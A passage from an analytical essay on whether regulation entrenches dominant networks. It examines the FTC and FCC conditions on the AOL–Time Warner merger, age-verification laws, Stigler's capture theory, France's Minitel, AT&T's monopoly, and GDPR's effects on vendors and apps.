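| Liability for posts (*Stratton Oakmont*, 1995) | Answer for every message if the service edited any | Services that could read everything, or that edited nothing | Section 230 overrode it in 1996 |
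| Children's privacy law (1998) | Get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13 | Services that already dealt with parents, and sites that could pay for staff | In force since 2000 |
| Internet telephony petition (1996) | Become a regulated carrier before selling calling software | Existing telephone companies | FCC never granted it |

### Age checks in the 2020s

The Supreme Court's 1997 decision rested partly on the technology of the time, which has since changed. Specialist companies now check ages from identity documents, bank records or a photograph of the user's face. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. According to the free-speech group FIRE's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* page, the Court used a less demanding test than it had applied to the Communications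 Decency Act. Most sites covered by the Texas law are commercial pornography sites, the kind of business that Dalzell predicted in 1996 would cope best.

Mississippi's 2024 law goes further. It requires social networks and similar services to make commercially reasonable efforts to verify the age of everyone in the state who opens an account, and to get a parent's consent for minors. Penalties can reach $10,000 per violation. After the Supreme Court let the state enforce the law while a lawsuit continued, Bluesky, a social network with a few dozen staff, blocked users in Mississippi in August 2025. It said that building and running the checks could overwhelm smaller providers and that the law would entrench the largest platforms. Like the ACLU's website, Bluesky was free, so it had no payment details to help verify ages and no fees to cover the cost of the checks.

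Mastodon had a different problem because it is free software that runs on thousands of separately owned servers, which exchange messages much as e-mail providers do. The German non-profit that develops it said it could not verify ages across these servers and left each owner to decide what to do. Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, pointed out that nobody could block Mississippi for the whole network.

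NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, brought the lawsuit against Mississippi. Both companies could afford age checks far more easily than Bluesky could, but like AOL in 1996, they had their own reasons to object. They stood to lose young users and to deter adults who did not want to prove their age. Meta has also campaigned for laws that would make Apple and Google check ages in their app stores, which would shift the cost to them.

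Bluesky introduced age checks in Britain that same summer. The British law required them only for adult material and certain features, and people who skipped the check could keep using the rest of the service.

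## What happened when regulators put conditions on AOL?

American regulators treated AOL as a dominant platform once, when it merged with Time Warner. The companies announced the deal on 10 January 2000, and two federal agencies reviewed it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to decide whether the merger would harm competition. The FCC had to approve the transfer of Time Warner's licences, so it could also consider whether the merger served the public interest. The FTC accepted a settlement in December 2000, the FCC approved the transfer in January 2001, and both attached conditions.

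According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2000), Time Warner's cable lines ran past 20.9 million homes and served 12.6 million of them, about 20% of American cable households. The FTC and the FCC both feared that the merged company would close those lines to rival ISPs. The FCC also feared that AOL's lead in instant messaging would grow into a lasting monopoly over newer services, such as video calls.

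### AOL changes sides on cable access

Cable companies could keep other ISPs off their lines, so most carried only one, which they partly owned. Time Warner carried Road Runner, which had an exclusive contract until the end of 2001. In 1998 AOL began an expensive campaign for "open access", meaning a legal right for every ISP to use cable lines on the same terms as the cable company's own ISP. According to the Cato Institute (2000), a libertarian think tank, other ISPs joined the campaign through the openNET Coalition. AOL also backed the cities in their dispute with AT&T and pressed the FCC for access when AT&T was buying two large cable companies.

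AOL then agreed to buy Time Warner, which owned cable systems. Time Warner's chief executive, Gerald Levin, said the companies would "take the open-access issue out of Washington". They preferred to promise access voluntarily, and on 29 February 2000 they published a memorandum committing the merged company to it, as Fusco reported in *AOL-Time Warner Commits to Broadband Competition* (2000). Three consumer groups compared what AOL and AT&T had told officials before and after each decided to buy cable companies. They concluded that both had sharply reversed their positions, according to a Consumers Union press release from that month, *Consumer Groups Challenge AOL and AT&T's Open Access Promises*.

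Time Warner's first offers seemed far from open access. It sent confidential terms to 40 ISPs in Texas, asking for 75% of their subscriber fees, 25% of their income from advertising and online sales, and a $50,000 deposit. An ISP charging $40 a month would have kept $10. EarthLink, the second-largest ISP, complained in September that such terms made it "difficult, if not impossible" for competitors to enter.

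EarthLink reached its own deal with Time Warner on 20 November, while the FTC was still reviewing the merger. EarthLink's chief executive, Garry Betty, told reporters that the agency "did help us perhaps get this done a little bit sooner", according to CNNMoney's *Time Warner opens access* (2000). Betty also thought Time Warner was sincere about letting in other ISPs.

### The FTC's terms

Before the merger, AOL earned money from members and advertisers whichever kind of line its members used, so it had every reason to be available on all of them. Rubinfeld and Singer (2001), in *Open Access to Broadband Networks*, described two kinds of discrimination that could follow from owning cable. The merged company could withhold AOL from rival lines (conduit discrimination) or block or slow other companies' material on its own lines (content discrimination).

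The main rival to cable was DSL, a fast connection over telephone wires, and AOL had been promoting it. Suppose the merged company earned $10 a month from an AOL member on DSL and $30 from one on Time Warner's cable. If AOL stopped promoting DSL in a Time Warner city, each customer who chose cable instead would bring in $20 more a month, and each who went to another ISP would bring in $10 less. The company would gain if more than a third of these customers chose cable. In a city where it owned no cable lines, it would only lose customers by doing this.

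The FTC required AOL to sell DSL in Time Warner's areas at a price comparable to what it charged elsewhere, and to promote it as actively.

The FTC barred Time Warner from selling AOL's broadband service in 20 named cable divisions, which had over 70% of its cable customers, until EarthLink's was available there. Time Warner then had 90 days to sign at least two more independent ISPs. In smaller divisions it had to sign three. If it missed a deadline, the FTC could appoint a trustee to make the contracts on the company's behalf.

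The settlement also let ISPs on Time Warner's lines claim any better terms AOL won from another cable company, so AOL could not bargain for cheap access elsewhere while charging those ISPs more. Time Warner could turn away further ISPs because it lacked capacity, but not because AOL might lose subscribers to them. It could not interfere with what the other ISPs carried. The FTC approved the five-year settlement 5–0.

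The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2001) added some protections for ISPs. It let an ISP on Time Warner's lines bill its customers directly and choose what they saw on their first screen, and it barred Time Warner from giving AOL better technical service. But the FCC refused requests for a general right of access to Time Warner's cable systems.

Rubinfeld and Singer judged the FTC's access conditions appropriate, partly because AOL had already used its position to keep members inside its service. Disney had revealed that its contract let AOL cancel if 25% or more of Disney's traffic left AOL's own offerings. The online florist 1-800-Flowers had agreed not to advertise competing online services.

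### The instant-messaging dispute

Until June 1999 AOL owned every significant instant-messaging service. It had the one built into its own software; AOL Instant Messenger (AIM), a free program for people who were not AOL members; and ICQ, which it had bought. Yahoo launched a rival on 21 June, and Microsoft followed with MSN Messenger on 22 July.

Microsoft designed its program so that people could also message users of AOL's network. AOL had not agreed to this and blocked the connection. Microsoft and other companies kept finding ways back in, and AOL kept blocking them. In June 2000 it blocked a smaller company, Odigo, and an AOL spokeswoman described such attempts as "hacking", according to IT World Canada's *FCC focuses on instant messaging in merger approval*.

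AOL cited privacy and security as its reasons for refusing connections. It was willing to connect some companies under licence, including EarthLink and the software firm Lotus, so it objected to connections it did not control. The FCC found the security argument unconvincing because AOL gave no details, and because Microsoft and Yahoo, which also had reputations to protect, did not share its concern.

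AOL said it supported interoperability, the ability of rival services to work together, and would help write a common standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Participants exchanged thousands of e-mails on the subject between August 1999 and October 2000. AOL sent eight of them, according to the chief executive of iCast, a competitor. The task force then suspended the work for lack of agreement. By November 2000, iCast and Tribal Voice, two of the small companies that had complained most to the FCC, were out of business.

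### Why messaging favoured the largest network

The Independent Institute, another free-market think tank, saw no network effect in AOL's e-mail because AOL exchanged mail with the internet. It also pointed out that Instant Messenger was free to people outside AOL. But Instant Messenger still did not connect to other networks, so someone who preferred Yahoo's program had to install AOL's as well to reach friends who used it, which made AOL's network larger.

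The FCC traced the problem to what it called the names and presence database, a company's record of its users' screen names and who was online. A messaging program could show only the friends in its own company's database. AOL's database had about 150 million registered names worldwide, more than all its competitors' combined. AOL was carrying almost five times as many instant messages a day as e-mails.

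It is less certain how much this was worth. In a footnote, the FCC suggested measuring a messaging network's strength by the square of its share, since the number of possible pairs of users grows roughly with the square of their number. In March 2000 AOL had 75.3% of users and Yahoo had 14%, which would have made AOL 29 times as strong as Yahoo. Most people write to only a few friends, so this measure surely exaggerates AOL's advantage. Yahoo also went on gaining users, which would be hard to explain if the gap had been that large.

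AOL answered that anyone could run several messaging programs at once, or move to a new one together with friends. The FCC replied that running several programs meant keeping several passwords and lists of friends, and that moving together was close to impossible. Two friends seldom have identical lists, so a group that moves nearly always leaves someone's friend behind.

In *Notice of Ex Parte Presentation*, AOL's lawyer, Ross (2000), denied that messaging had "tipped" to AOL, that is, that users had begun to join it simply because everyone else had. The letter came with charts of market data and an analysis by the economist Steven Salop, addressed to the FCC's chief economist, Gerald Faulhaber. Microsoft had hired an economist to argue the opposite.

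### The condition on video messaging

The FCC did not order AOL to open its existing text messaging service, because AOL had built its lead there before the merger and the agency could deal only with harm the merger would cause. It worried that AOL would use the same database for the next generation of services. An AOL video service could start with tens of millions of people to call, while a newcomer's would start with none. Time Warner would add films and news clips to send, cable customers to sell to, and control over lines on which rivals' video might arrive slow and choppy.

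The condition therefore applied only when AOL Time Warner wanted to offer messaging with streaming video over its own broadband lines. Before it could do so, the company had to satisfy the FCC in one of three ways:

1. It could adopt a recognised public standard that let its servers exchange messages and online status with other companies' servers.
2. It could sign a contract to connect with one significant competitor, sign two more within 180 days, and negotiate in good faith with anyone else who asked.
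3. It could show by "clear and convincing evidence" that circumstances had changed and the condition no longer served the public. If it relied on market share, it had to show that it had not been dominant for four months in a row.

The company also had to report on its progress every 180 days, and the condition would expire after five years. The FCC chose video because AOL had already added voice and games to its messaging service but not video, so a breach would be easy to spot.

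Faulhaber (2002), in *Network effects and merger analysis*, called the condition a new departure in antitrust analysis for industries with network effects. Regulators usually wait for a company to abuse a market, or at least for the market to exist. Here they acted on a prediction about a service that AOL had not launched, which makes the condition a precautionary rule as well as an access rule. Unlike the Communications Decency Act, the condition bound only the leading company, so Yahoo, Microsoft and any start-up could offer video messaging without permission.

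### AOL's share falls

In April 2003 AOL Time Warner chose the third option and asked the FCC to lift the condition. The figures below come from the measurement firm comScore Media Metrix, as reported in the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003). AOL's share includes AIM and ICQ.

| Period | AOL | Microsoft | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 100% | not yet open | opened 21 June |
| March 2000 | 75.3% | 10.7% | 14.0% |
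| December 2000 | 61.5% | no figure | no figure |
| November 2002 to February 2003 | 58.5% | 22.2% | 19.3% |

The FCC dated the rivals' early figures to October 2000, but those figures and AOL's share for March add up to 100%, so the date is probably wrong. From October 2002 the firm counted only people who had sent or received a message that month, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

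Even so, AOL's share fell by about 14 percentage points in the nine months before the FCC imposed its condition and by only 3 in the two years after, so the condition cannot have caused the larger fall. The prospect of regulation might have contributed a little, since the FCC thought in 2001 that some companies had entered messaging because they hoped regulators would make AOL connect with them. Microsoft hardly needed that encouragement, because it could put its program on the Windows desktop.

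These shares also understate AOL's reach, because anyone who used two services was counted twice. BellSouth, a telephone company that wanted to keep the condition, cited a survey in which 20% of AOL's messaging users also had another service. In February 2003 AOL had 51 million users and its two rivals had 36.2 million between them. If 20% of AOL's users, or 10.2 million people, also used a rival, there were at most 77 million users in all, and AOL reached at least 66% of them.

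In 2001 the FCC had treated the use of several messaging programs as a nuisance that people put up with because AOL would not connect with rival services, but in 2003 it took the same habit as a sign that users were not locked in. Both views had some truth, since running a second program was tiresome but free. By then a program called Trillian also let people use all three networks from one window.

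Faulhaber, who had left the FCC, and David Farber, who had also worked there during the merger review, urged caution. They argued that AOL still dominated the market with a 58.5% share, and that only a dominant company would refuse to connect with others. They conceded that two stable competitors made tipping less of a danger than before. AOL had its own former FCC chief economist, William Rogerson, who counted "three strong and stable competitors" and noted that Microsoft and Yahoo already offered video, as InternetNews' *FCC to Lift AOL Video IM Ban* reported.

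The FCC lifted the condition in August 2003 by three votes to two, with both Democrats voting against, according to the Associated Press' *FCC to allow AOL to add video features to instant-messaging software* (2003). Copps and Adelstein objected in *Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein, Dissenting* that AOL still had more users than all its rivals combined. They also thought that AOL had to supply convincing evidence, and that the majority had shifted this burden to AOL's opponents by dismissing their arguments for lack of data.

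AOL did not dominate video messaging after 2003. Microsoft and Yahoo connected their messaging services to each other in 2006. AOL closed Instant Messenger in December 2017, long after most of its users had moved to social networks and messaging on their phones.

### Cable access after the merger

EarthLink got access to Time Warner's lines, which gave customers there a choice of ISP that most cable customers lacked. That choice did not spread to the wider market. In 2002 the FCC classified cable internet as an information service, which left cable companies with no general duty to carry other ISPs, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2005. The FTC's terms covered one company with a fifth of cable households and lapsed after five years.

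By 2005 independent ISPs were asking the government for protection. In *Life Support for Unaffiliated ISPs?*, Crandall and Singer discussed this request. Singer had co-written the 2001 defence of the conditions.

Time Warner's lines let AOL reach broadband customers in only part of the country. The general rule AOL had wanted in 1998 would have helped it more, because it could have kept serving members who moved to any cable network, though it would still have had to persuade them to pay extra.

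The FCC's own conditions formally lasted longer, though they mostly had little practical effect. The FCC's *Order* (2012) ended several of them because Time Warner no longer owned AOL or its cable business. It kept the rule against favouring AOL over other ISPs because Time Warner had not asked for its removal. The FCC invited comments on that rule in June 2012.

### Were the conditions worth having?

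The simplest objection to the conditions is that competition curbed AOL's dominance without them. The Cato Institute's *Federal Regulators Not AOL's Buddylist* called the messaging condition a "senseless concession" as soon as the FCC announced it, and market figures supported that view. Brookings' *Internet gatekeeping policies and the test of time* later described the conditions as too draconian and wrote that the FCC had admitted its error by rescinding them. That account has mistakes. The FTC, not the FCC, required Time Warner to admit other ISPs, and the FCC never required AOL to open text messaging. The FCC also ended the conditions in 2012 because the merged company had broken up, which is little evidence of whether they were needed in 2001.

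Michael Powell had opposed the messaging condition as a commissioner and was the FCC's chairman when it ended. In *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell*, he argued that it had kept a third competitor out of video messaging. He also found its design flawed because AOL could get out of the condition by signing a contract with a significant rival, but the obvious candidates, Microsoft and Yahoo, were already selling video and had little reason to help AOL join them. Neither company asked the FCC to keep the condition.

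As early as January 2001, a coalition of AOL's rivals that included Microsoft and Yahoo doubted that the condition would be effective, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Competitors say instant messaging decision little help*. They were right about text messaging, the service people actually used. AOL filed its progress reports but never opened its network to Microsoft or Yahoo while the condition lasted.

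The best argument for the condition is that it stopped AOL from extending its lead in text messaging to video before competitors were established there. Nobody can test that directly, because AOL did not get the chance to try. By the time it was free to compete, Microsoft and Yahoo had been offering video for some time, and the condition may have given them part of that head start. But AOL was already losing share in text messaging, where it had every advantage the FCC described and faced no restriction, so it probably would not have kept a lead in video for long either.

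## Do rules usually protect the dominant network?

The FCC's condition applied only to AOL. Most rules cover a whole market, and many economists expect such rules to strengthen the leading firm against newcomers, an effect called entrenchment. France's Minitel, the American telephone monopoly and Europe's data protection law all hindered newcomers, but some established firms benefited much more than others.

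### Why economists expect entrenchment

George Stigler gave the best-known statement of this view in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek out the regulation they face and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, limits on entry, rules that hold back substitutes, or help in fixing prices. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek limits on entry, because it would have to share a subsidy with every firm that entered.

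In 1971 there was plenty of evidence that regulation protected established firms. The board that licensed American airlines had not let any new major carrier start since 1938. The agency that insured bank deposits had cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60%. The number of licensed long-distance trucking firms had fallen for decades, even though the freight they carried had grown enormously and more than 5,000 applicants a year were still seeking licenses.

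Rules that looked like safety measures could also protect railways from trucks. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Stigler compared truck weight limits across 48 states and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried freight too far for trucks to compete, and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The link with better roads could also reflect the public interest, since heavy trucks ruin bad roads.

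According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, makes the milder claim that a rule can favour large firms even if none of them asked for it. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear that cost more easily than a small one. The American banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer, but their costs drove many small banks out of business.

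The effect is easiest to see with a rule that requires permission in advance. A newcomer will apply only if:

chance of approval × (profit once open − cost of complying) > cost of applying

Suppose a new service would earn $1 million, complying with the rules costs $200,000 and applying for a licence costs $300,000. With an even chance of approval, the newcomer's expected return after compliance is $400,000, which is more than the cost of applying, so it applies. If the chance falls to one in three, the expected return falls to $267,000 and the newcomer gives up. A smaller service that would earn $250,000 would never apply, although it would have opened and made $50,000 if no licence were required. The established firm already has its approval and pays only for compliance.

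*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies the argument to new technology. Large firms gain a lot from a favourable rule and so lobby hard for it, while each member of the public loses only a little and hardly notices. Dickinson therefore expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He would rather let courts apply general law on fraud and harm than have legislatures write special rules early.

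How far this goes is disputed. An essay in the journal ProMarket, published by a Chicago research centre named after Stigler, lists five weaknesses in his 1971 article, beginning with overclaiming. People now use the article as shorthand for "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase.

Stigler's own figures include a case in which regulation favoured small firms. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries an import quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8%. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, and Stigler thought that public controls in industries with many firms typically favour them in this way. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting who will benefit from a rule based on size alone.

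### France's Minitel

Minitel is the nearest equivalent to an AOL run under close state supervision. In the 1970s France had one of the worst telephone networks in the industrialised world. A 1978 report to the president proposed combining telephones with computers, and from 1983 the state telephone administration, later France Télécom, gave telephone customers a free terminal with a small screen and keyboard. People used it first to look up phone numbers, then to book trains, check bank balances, read newspapers and chat. To reach a service, they dialled a short number and typed a code, such as 3615 and then LEMONDE for the newspaper *Le Monde*.

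The telephone administration also collected payment for the services. Under the Kiosk system, which opened to the general public in 1984, users paid for their time online through their phone bill and needed no subscription or card. The administration kept about a third and passed the rest to the service. OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998) put the cost of starting a service at as little as 100,000 francs. At 58.40 francs an hour, a common consumer rate, a service that kept two-thirds would have earned that back after about 2,600 hours of use, before running costs.

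For Minitel services, permission was harder to get than money. The French state had to approve each computer that offered a service. Newspapers, afraid of losing readers and advertising, lobbied heavily and won a rule that only publishers could use the consumer Kiosk. Applicants needed a registration number from the commission that certifies French periodicals. *Minitel* (Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll, IEEE Spectrum, 2017) describes how entrepreneurs got round this. Some printed fake newspapers, known as the "ghost press", to qualify for a number, and others bought access from those who already had it. The administration usually connected them anyway, since it earned a third of their revenue.

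In 1990 the government tightened the rule by requiring applicants to have held a press number for two years. By then part of the protected industry wanted to drop the arrangement. *Minitel*, a written question that the member of parliament Jacques Godfrain put to the telecommunications minister that June, quoted a federation of magazine publishers that called the press's position a "legal monopoly" on some messaging services and an obstacle to reform. The minister replied that nobody had proposed a change. In November, a second question from Godfrain (1990), also titled *Minitel*, asked whether it was improper to start a publication merely to get onto the Kiosk. The minister declined to judge publishers' motives but endorsed the two-year condition. Newspapers and magazines had therefore kept their privilege for at least six years.

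It did little to limit the number of services. The table gives OECD figures for October of each year, except for the hours, which are annual and exclude the telephone directory.

| Year | Terminals | Services | Hours of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.9 million | 1,889 | no figure |
| 1987 | 3.4 million | 7,196 | 52.4 million |
| 1989 | 5.1 million | 12,377 | 70.1 million |
| 1991 | 6.0 million | 17,297 | 82.7 million |
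| 1993 | 6.5 million | 23,227 | 89.7 million |
| 1995 | 6.4 million | 25,100 | 84.0 million |
| 1997 | 6.2 million | 25,201 | 83.0 million |

The number of services nearly doubled between 1989 and 1993, although the two-year condition took effect in the middle of that period. Some of these were business services that entered on other numbers, so we can't tell from the table how many consumer services the rule kept out. Still, it clearly didn't keep out every new service.

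A refused applicant could also appeal to the advisory committee that handled disputes. Histelfrance's *Les sages du Minitel* (2025) reproduces a January 1990 France Télécom magazine article about the committee. France Télécom had to send a warning and consult the committee before it cancelled a contract, and the service could then go to court. The committee's secretary said only 5% of services caused problems and just one refused applicant had ever come to the committee. Refusals may have been rare and fair, or applicants may have found it easier to buy a press number from someone else. Newspapers also had seats on the committee, so established publishers helped judge would-be competitors. The same contract required each service to monitor its public messages constantly, a duty much like the one Prodigy had taken on voluntarily.

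Mailland and Driscoll call Minitel a "public platform for private innovation" because services ran their own computers, chose their own software and could challenge a refusal. A publisher that AOL turned away had no such appeal. In *An Antique Land*, a review of their book, Thierry (2018) repeats their quotation from the investor Jacques Vallée, who called Minitel "a closed system with no ability to grow organically". The growth in the table is hard to reconcile with that claim, but critics were right that the underlying network was closed. Private computers could not connect directly to one another, so every exchange passed through the state's network, and anyone who wanted to improve that network had to persuade France Télécom.

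The amount of regulation does not explain Minitel's size. *The Dynamics of Videotex Development in Britain, France and Germany* (Schneider, Charon and colleagues, 1991) compares it with two similar state-sponsored services. Britain's Prestel had no special rules and reached about 150,000 subscribers. Germany's Bildschirmtext had the strictest rules, with media laws in every state and a requirement that users confirm their request for certain pages, and reached 250,000. France fell in between and had more than 5 million. The study attributes the difference mainly to Minitel's free terminals, its simple billing and the freedom of services to run their own machines. Prestel kept everything on the Post Office's central computers. Japan's i-mode, which the mobile company NTT DoCoMo opened in 1999, was closer to the French design. DoCoMo billed for the sites on its official menu and kept 9%, but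 users could also reach sites it had not approved.

### Did Minitel delay the internet in France?

In August 1997 the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that Minitel could hold back newer technology. Minitel had 14.5 million users that year, and the internet had about 1.1 million in France, according to *Lessons learned from Minitel for the Internet* (1998), which drew on France Télécom's market research. Home computer ownership had also grown more slowly in France, from 11% of homes in 1990 to 14.3% in 1995, while in the United States it rose from 15% to 25.5%.

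Brousseau and Kraemer (2003), in *Globalization and E-Commerce III*, count Minitel, a free terminal that did many of the same things, as one of several causes of that widening gap. They also cite weak household demand for much of the 1990s, internet access that was scarce and expensive until about 1997, and managers who were busy adapting firms to foreign competition. They found that France began to catch up in 1999 and 2000. Only 14% of Italian homes and 12% of Spanish homes had a computer in 1995, though neither country had anything like Minitel.

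Benghozi and Licoppe (2003), in *Technological national learning in France*, blame France's early lead in online commerce rather than France Télécom's monopoly. The two are hard to separate, because France Télécom paid for that lead with its telephone profits. Companies that sold through Minitel also had their own reasons to resist the internet. The OECD reported that Louis Roncin, who headed their trade association, thought most of them wanted to keep the old network because it would shelter them from the internet's fiercer competition. They earned money for every minute a customer stayed, so they had little reason to make their pages faster, and most websites had no comparable way to charge.

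Minitel probably delayed the internet in France by a few years, but no French rule kept the internet out. People kept using Minitel because it worked, and the companies that supplied it stayed because it made them money. Fletcher adds in *Videotex, the Internet, and Innovation in France and the United States* that each new terminal was only slightly better than the last. Use started falling after 1993, when hardly any French household was on the internet and users were already complaining about price and speed. By 2005 it had fallen to 20 million hours a year, and France Télécom closed the network in 2012.

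### AT&T's seventy years

AT&T's monopoly lasted much longer, and regulation did far more to sustain it. Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies then opened. By 1907 they had about half of America's telephones. AT&T refused to connect many of them to its long-distance lines and bought others, until the Justice Department threatened antitrust action against its expansion.

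In December 1913 AT&T settled with a letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment, promising to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independents use its long-distance lines. The commitment did not cover local calls between competing companies in the same town, so a shop that wanted calls from all its customers still needed two telephones. Most towns preferred one company. In 1921 Congress let telephone companies merge with a regulator's approval, and AT&T started buying competitors again. By the mid-1930s it had about four-fifths of the country's telephones.

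Regulators then kept competitors out. The Communications Act of 1934 rested on the idea that telephone service was a natural monopoly, a business in which one network is cheaper than two. A company needed a certificate from the FCC to build an interstate line, and state commissions rarely admitted a second local company. Brookings describes this as a bargain in which AT&T agreed to serve everyone and connect others in exchange for its dominant position.

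The need for a certificate delayed the small company that became MCI. In 1963 it asked the FCC for permission to sell private business lines between Chicago and St Louis, using microwave radio instead of wires. AT&T objected. The FCC approved the application in 1969, by four votes to three. The line opened in 1972, nine years after the company applied, and few start-ups can wait that long for their first customer.

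Rules protected AT&T in long distance for decades, while high costs protected the local networks even after the rules changed. AT&T's defenders could say that its wires made it a monopoly and that the certificates merely recognised this. That is plausible for local service, where running a second wire to every house is expensive, but weak for long distance once microwave towers were available. When the government broke up AT&T in 1984, the new local companies had to give its long-distance rivals connections as good as AT&T's own. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to about half by the mid-1990s, while the local companies lost hardly any customers in the same period.

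Government therefore entrenched AT&T in telephones but, through the 1956 settlement, helped to keep it from becoming a dominant AOL.

### Europe's data protection law

Entrenchment is easier to measure with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it took effect across the European Union on one day, 25 May 2018. It requires a legal basis, often consent, for handling personal data, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Nobody needs a licence to open a website or app, but the owner must keep track of what data it collects and who else receives it.

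Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor counts, video and similar services. Their sample of more than 27,000 sites combined the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Throughout 2018 they visited these sites with software that appeared to be a user in France and recorded which outside companies each page contacted.

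One week after the law took effect, sites used 15% fewer vendors. Three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, which is good evidence that the law caused it. Concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase.

The vendor market can become more concentrated when sites use fewer vendors. Suppose one large vendor serves 80 sites and 20 small vendors serve six each, for a total of 200 contracts. A common measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of each vendor's share of contracts, is 0.178 here. If the large vendor falls to 75 contracts and the small ones fall from a combined 120 to 95, total contracts drop by 15%. Concentration rises by 18% to 0.210, because the small vendors lose 21% of their contracts and the large one loses 6%.

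The increase did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, so it probably came from the choices of website owners. An owner who fears a fine has reason to keep the vendors it trusts to follow the law and drop the rest. This favours large firms in a different way from high compliance costs, because a small vendor can follow every rule and still lose customers who cannot easily check that it does.

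The effect had mostly faded by the end of 2018, when both the number of vendors and their concentration were back to where they had been before the law, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about the reasons, because the industry had been adding vendors for more than a decade and they had no clean comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the law. Regulators also did little to enforce it at first, and issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. In a survey, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said that they lacked money, staff or technical means. Websites may simply have relaxed their compliance. A strictly enforced law might have had a more lasting effect, in either direction.

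Later summaries tend to omit that the 17% rise had mostly disappeared within seven months. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports the rise and concludes that small firms are at a growing disadvantage, but a mostly temporary increase is weak evidence for that conclusion.

The evidence on phone apps looks worse for GDPR. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and that the entry of new apps fell by half. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter, they estimated that in the long run the law cut both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

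The loss of new apps matters more than the exit of existing ones, many of which their owners may have already abandoned. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that entry fell by 47% and that the number of new apps that went on to succeed fell by more than 40%. If the law had discouraged only hopeless ideas, the number of successes would have barely changed. Developers evidently can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when they launch about half as many, they lose nearly half of the successes.

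It is hard to attribute all of this to the law because Google was also removing low-quality apps from its store in those years, more than 700,000 in 2017 alone by its own count. Without Google's records, nobody outside the company can say how many of the missing apps it removed. The size of the law's effect is therefore doubtful, although a new fixed cost should in theory reduce entry by small developers.

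Other studies have found less change, or change in the opposite direction. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) studied the software in British apps that sends user data to other companies. It found that the law had not greatly changed how that software was distributed across apps, and that a few companies dominated the market both before and after. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) examined the companies that make cookie-consent pop-ups. Fewer than 20 were active before the law, and one of them, Iubenda, had more than 40% of the websites that used such a tool. Newcomers quickly took much of its share, and one, Cookiebot, had 16.1% by the end of 2020. The law created most of the demand for these tools, so newcomers could compete for customers Iubenda had never signed up. Entrenchment is less likely where a rule makes a market grow quickly.

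### Rules that weakened the leader

Some rules are designed to work against large networks. Mobile phone customers in the United States used to lose their number when they switched carriers, much as AOL's members lost their e-mail address when they left. The FCC required carriers to let customers keep their numbers from November 2003, after several postponements and a failed lawsuit by the industry's trade association. The industry's long opposition suggests that large carriers did not expect the rule to protect them.

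Number portability removes part of the switching cost. In the earlier example of AOL and a better rival, removing the $3 switching cost would leave the two services tied at $15. Adding a gateway would put the rival ahead, $20 to $16. Telephone networks already connected to one another, so only portability was missing. Small companies had to pay to install the necessary systems, but Congress had let small local telephone companies ask their state regulators to suspend the duty.

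India's regulator went further in February 2016 and banned mobile companies from charging different prices for data depending on the website. The ban ended Free Basics, a service from Facebook and the operator Reliance Communications that gave users free access to Facebook and a set of other sites that met its technical conditions. A rival to any of those sites would have had to compete with a site that users could visit for free. The rule was precautionary, because the regulator acted before anyone had shown that Free Basics harmed competition, but it imposed no requirements on start-ups.

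Facebook reasonably objected that the ban hurt people who couldn't afford to go online at all. The objection weakened that September, when a new operator, Jio, began giving away data that worked on any site, and the other operators cut their prices. Facebook remained hugely popular in India. The ban stopped it from gaining an advantage through the phone networks but didn't reduce the advantage it already had.

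### Which features of a rule predict entrenchment

The table compares these rules on four features that seem to matter.

| Rule | Approval needed first | Fixed cost for newcomers | Relief for small firms | Help in connecting to or leaving the leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's regulation | Yes | Years of hearings | None for a new long-distance line | Limited until the 1970s | One firm led for seven decades |
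| Minitel's Kiosk | Yes, with a press number | A publication, real or fake | None | Equal access for approved services | Publishers gained an advantage, but newcomers got round it |
| GDPR | No | Legal and technical work | Lighter record-keeping | Users can ask for their data | Short-lived concentration, fewer new apps |
| Number portability | No | New systems | Small local companies could seek a suspension | Yes | Customers could leave more easily |
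| India's pricing ban | No | Almost none | Not needed | Equal prices for every site | Free Basics closed |

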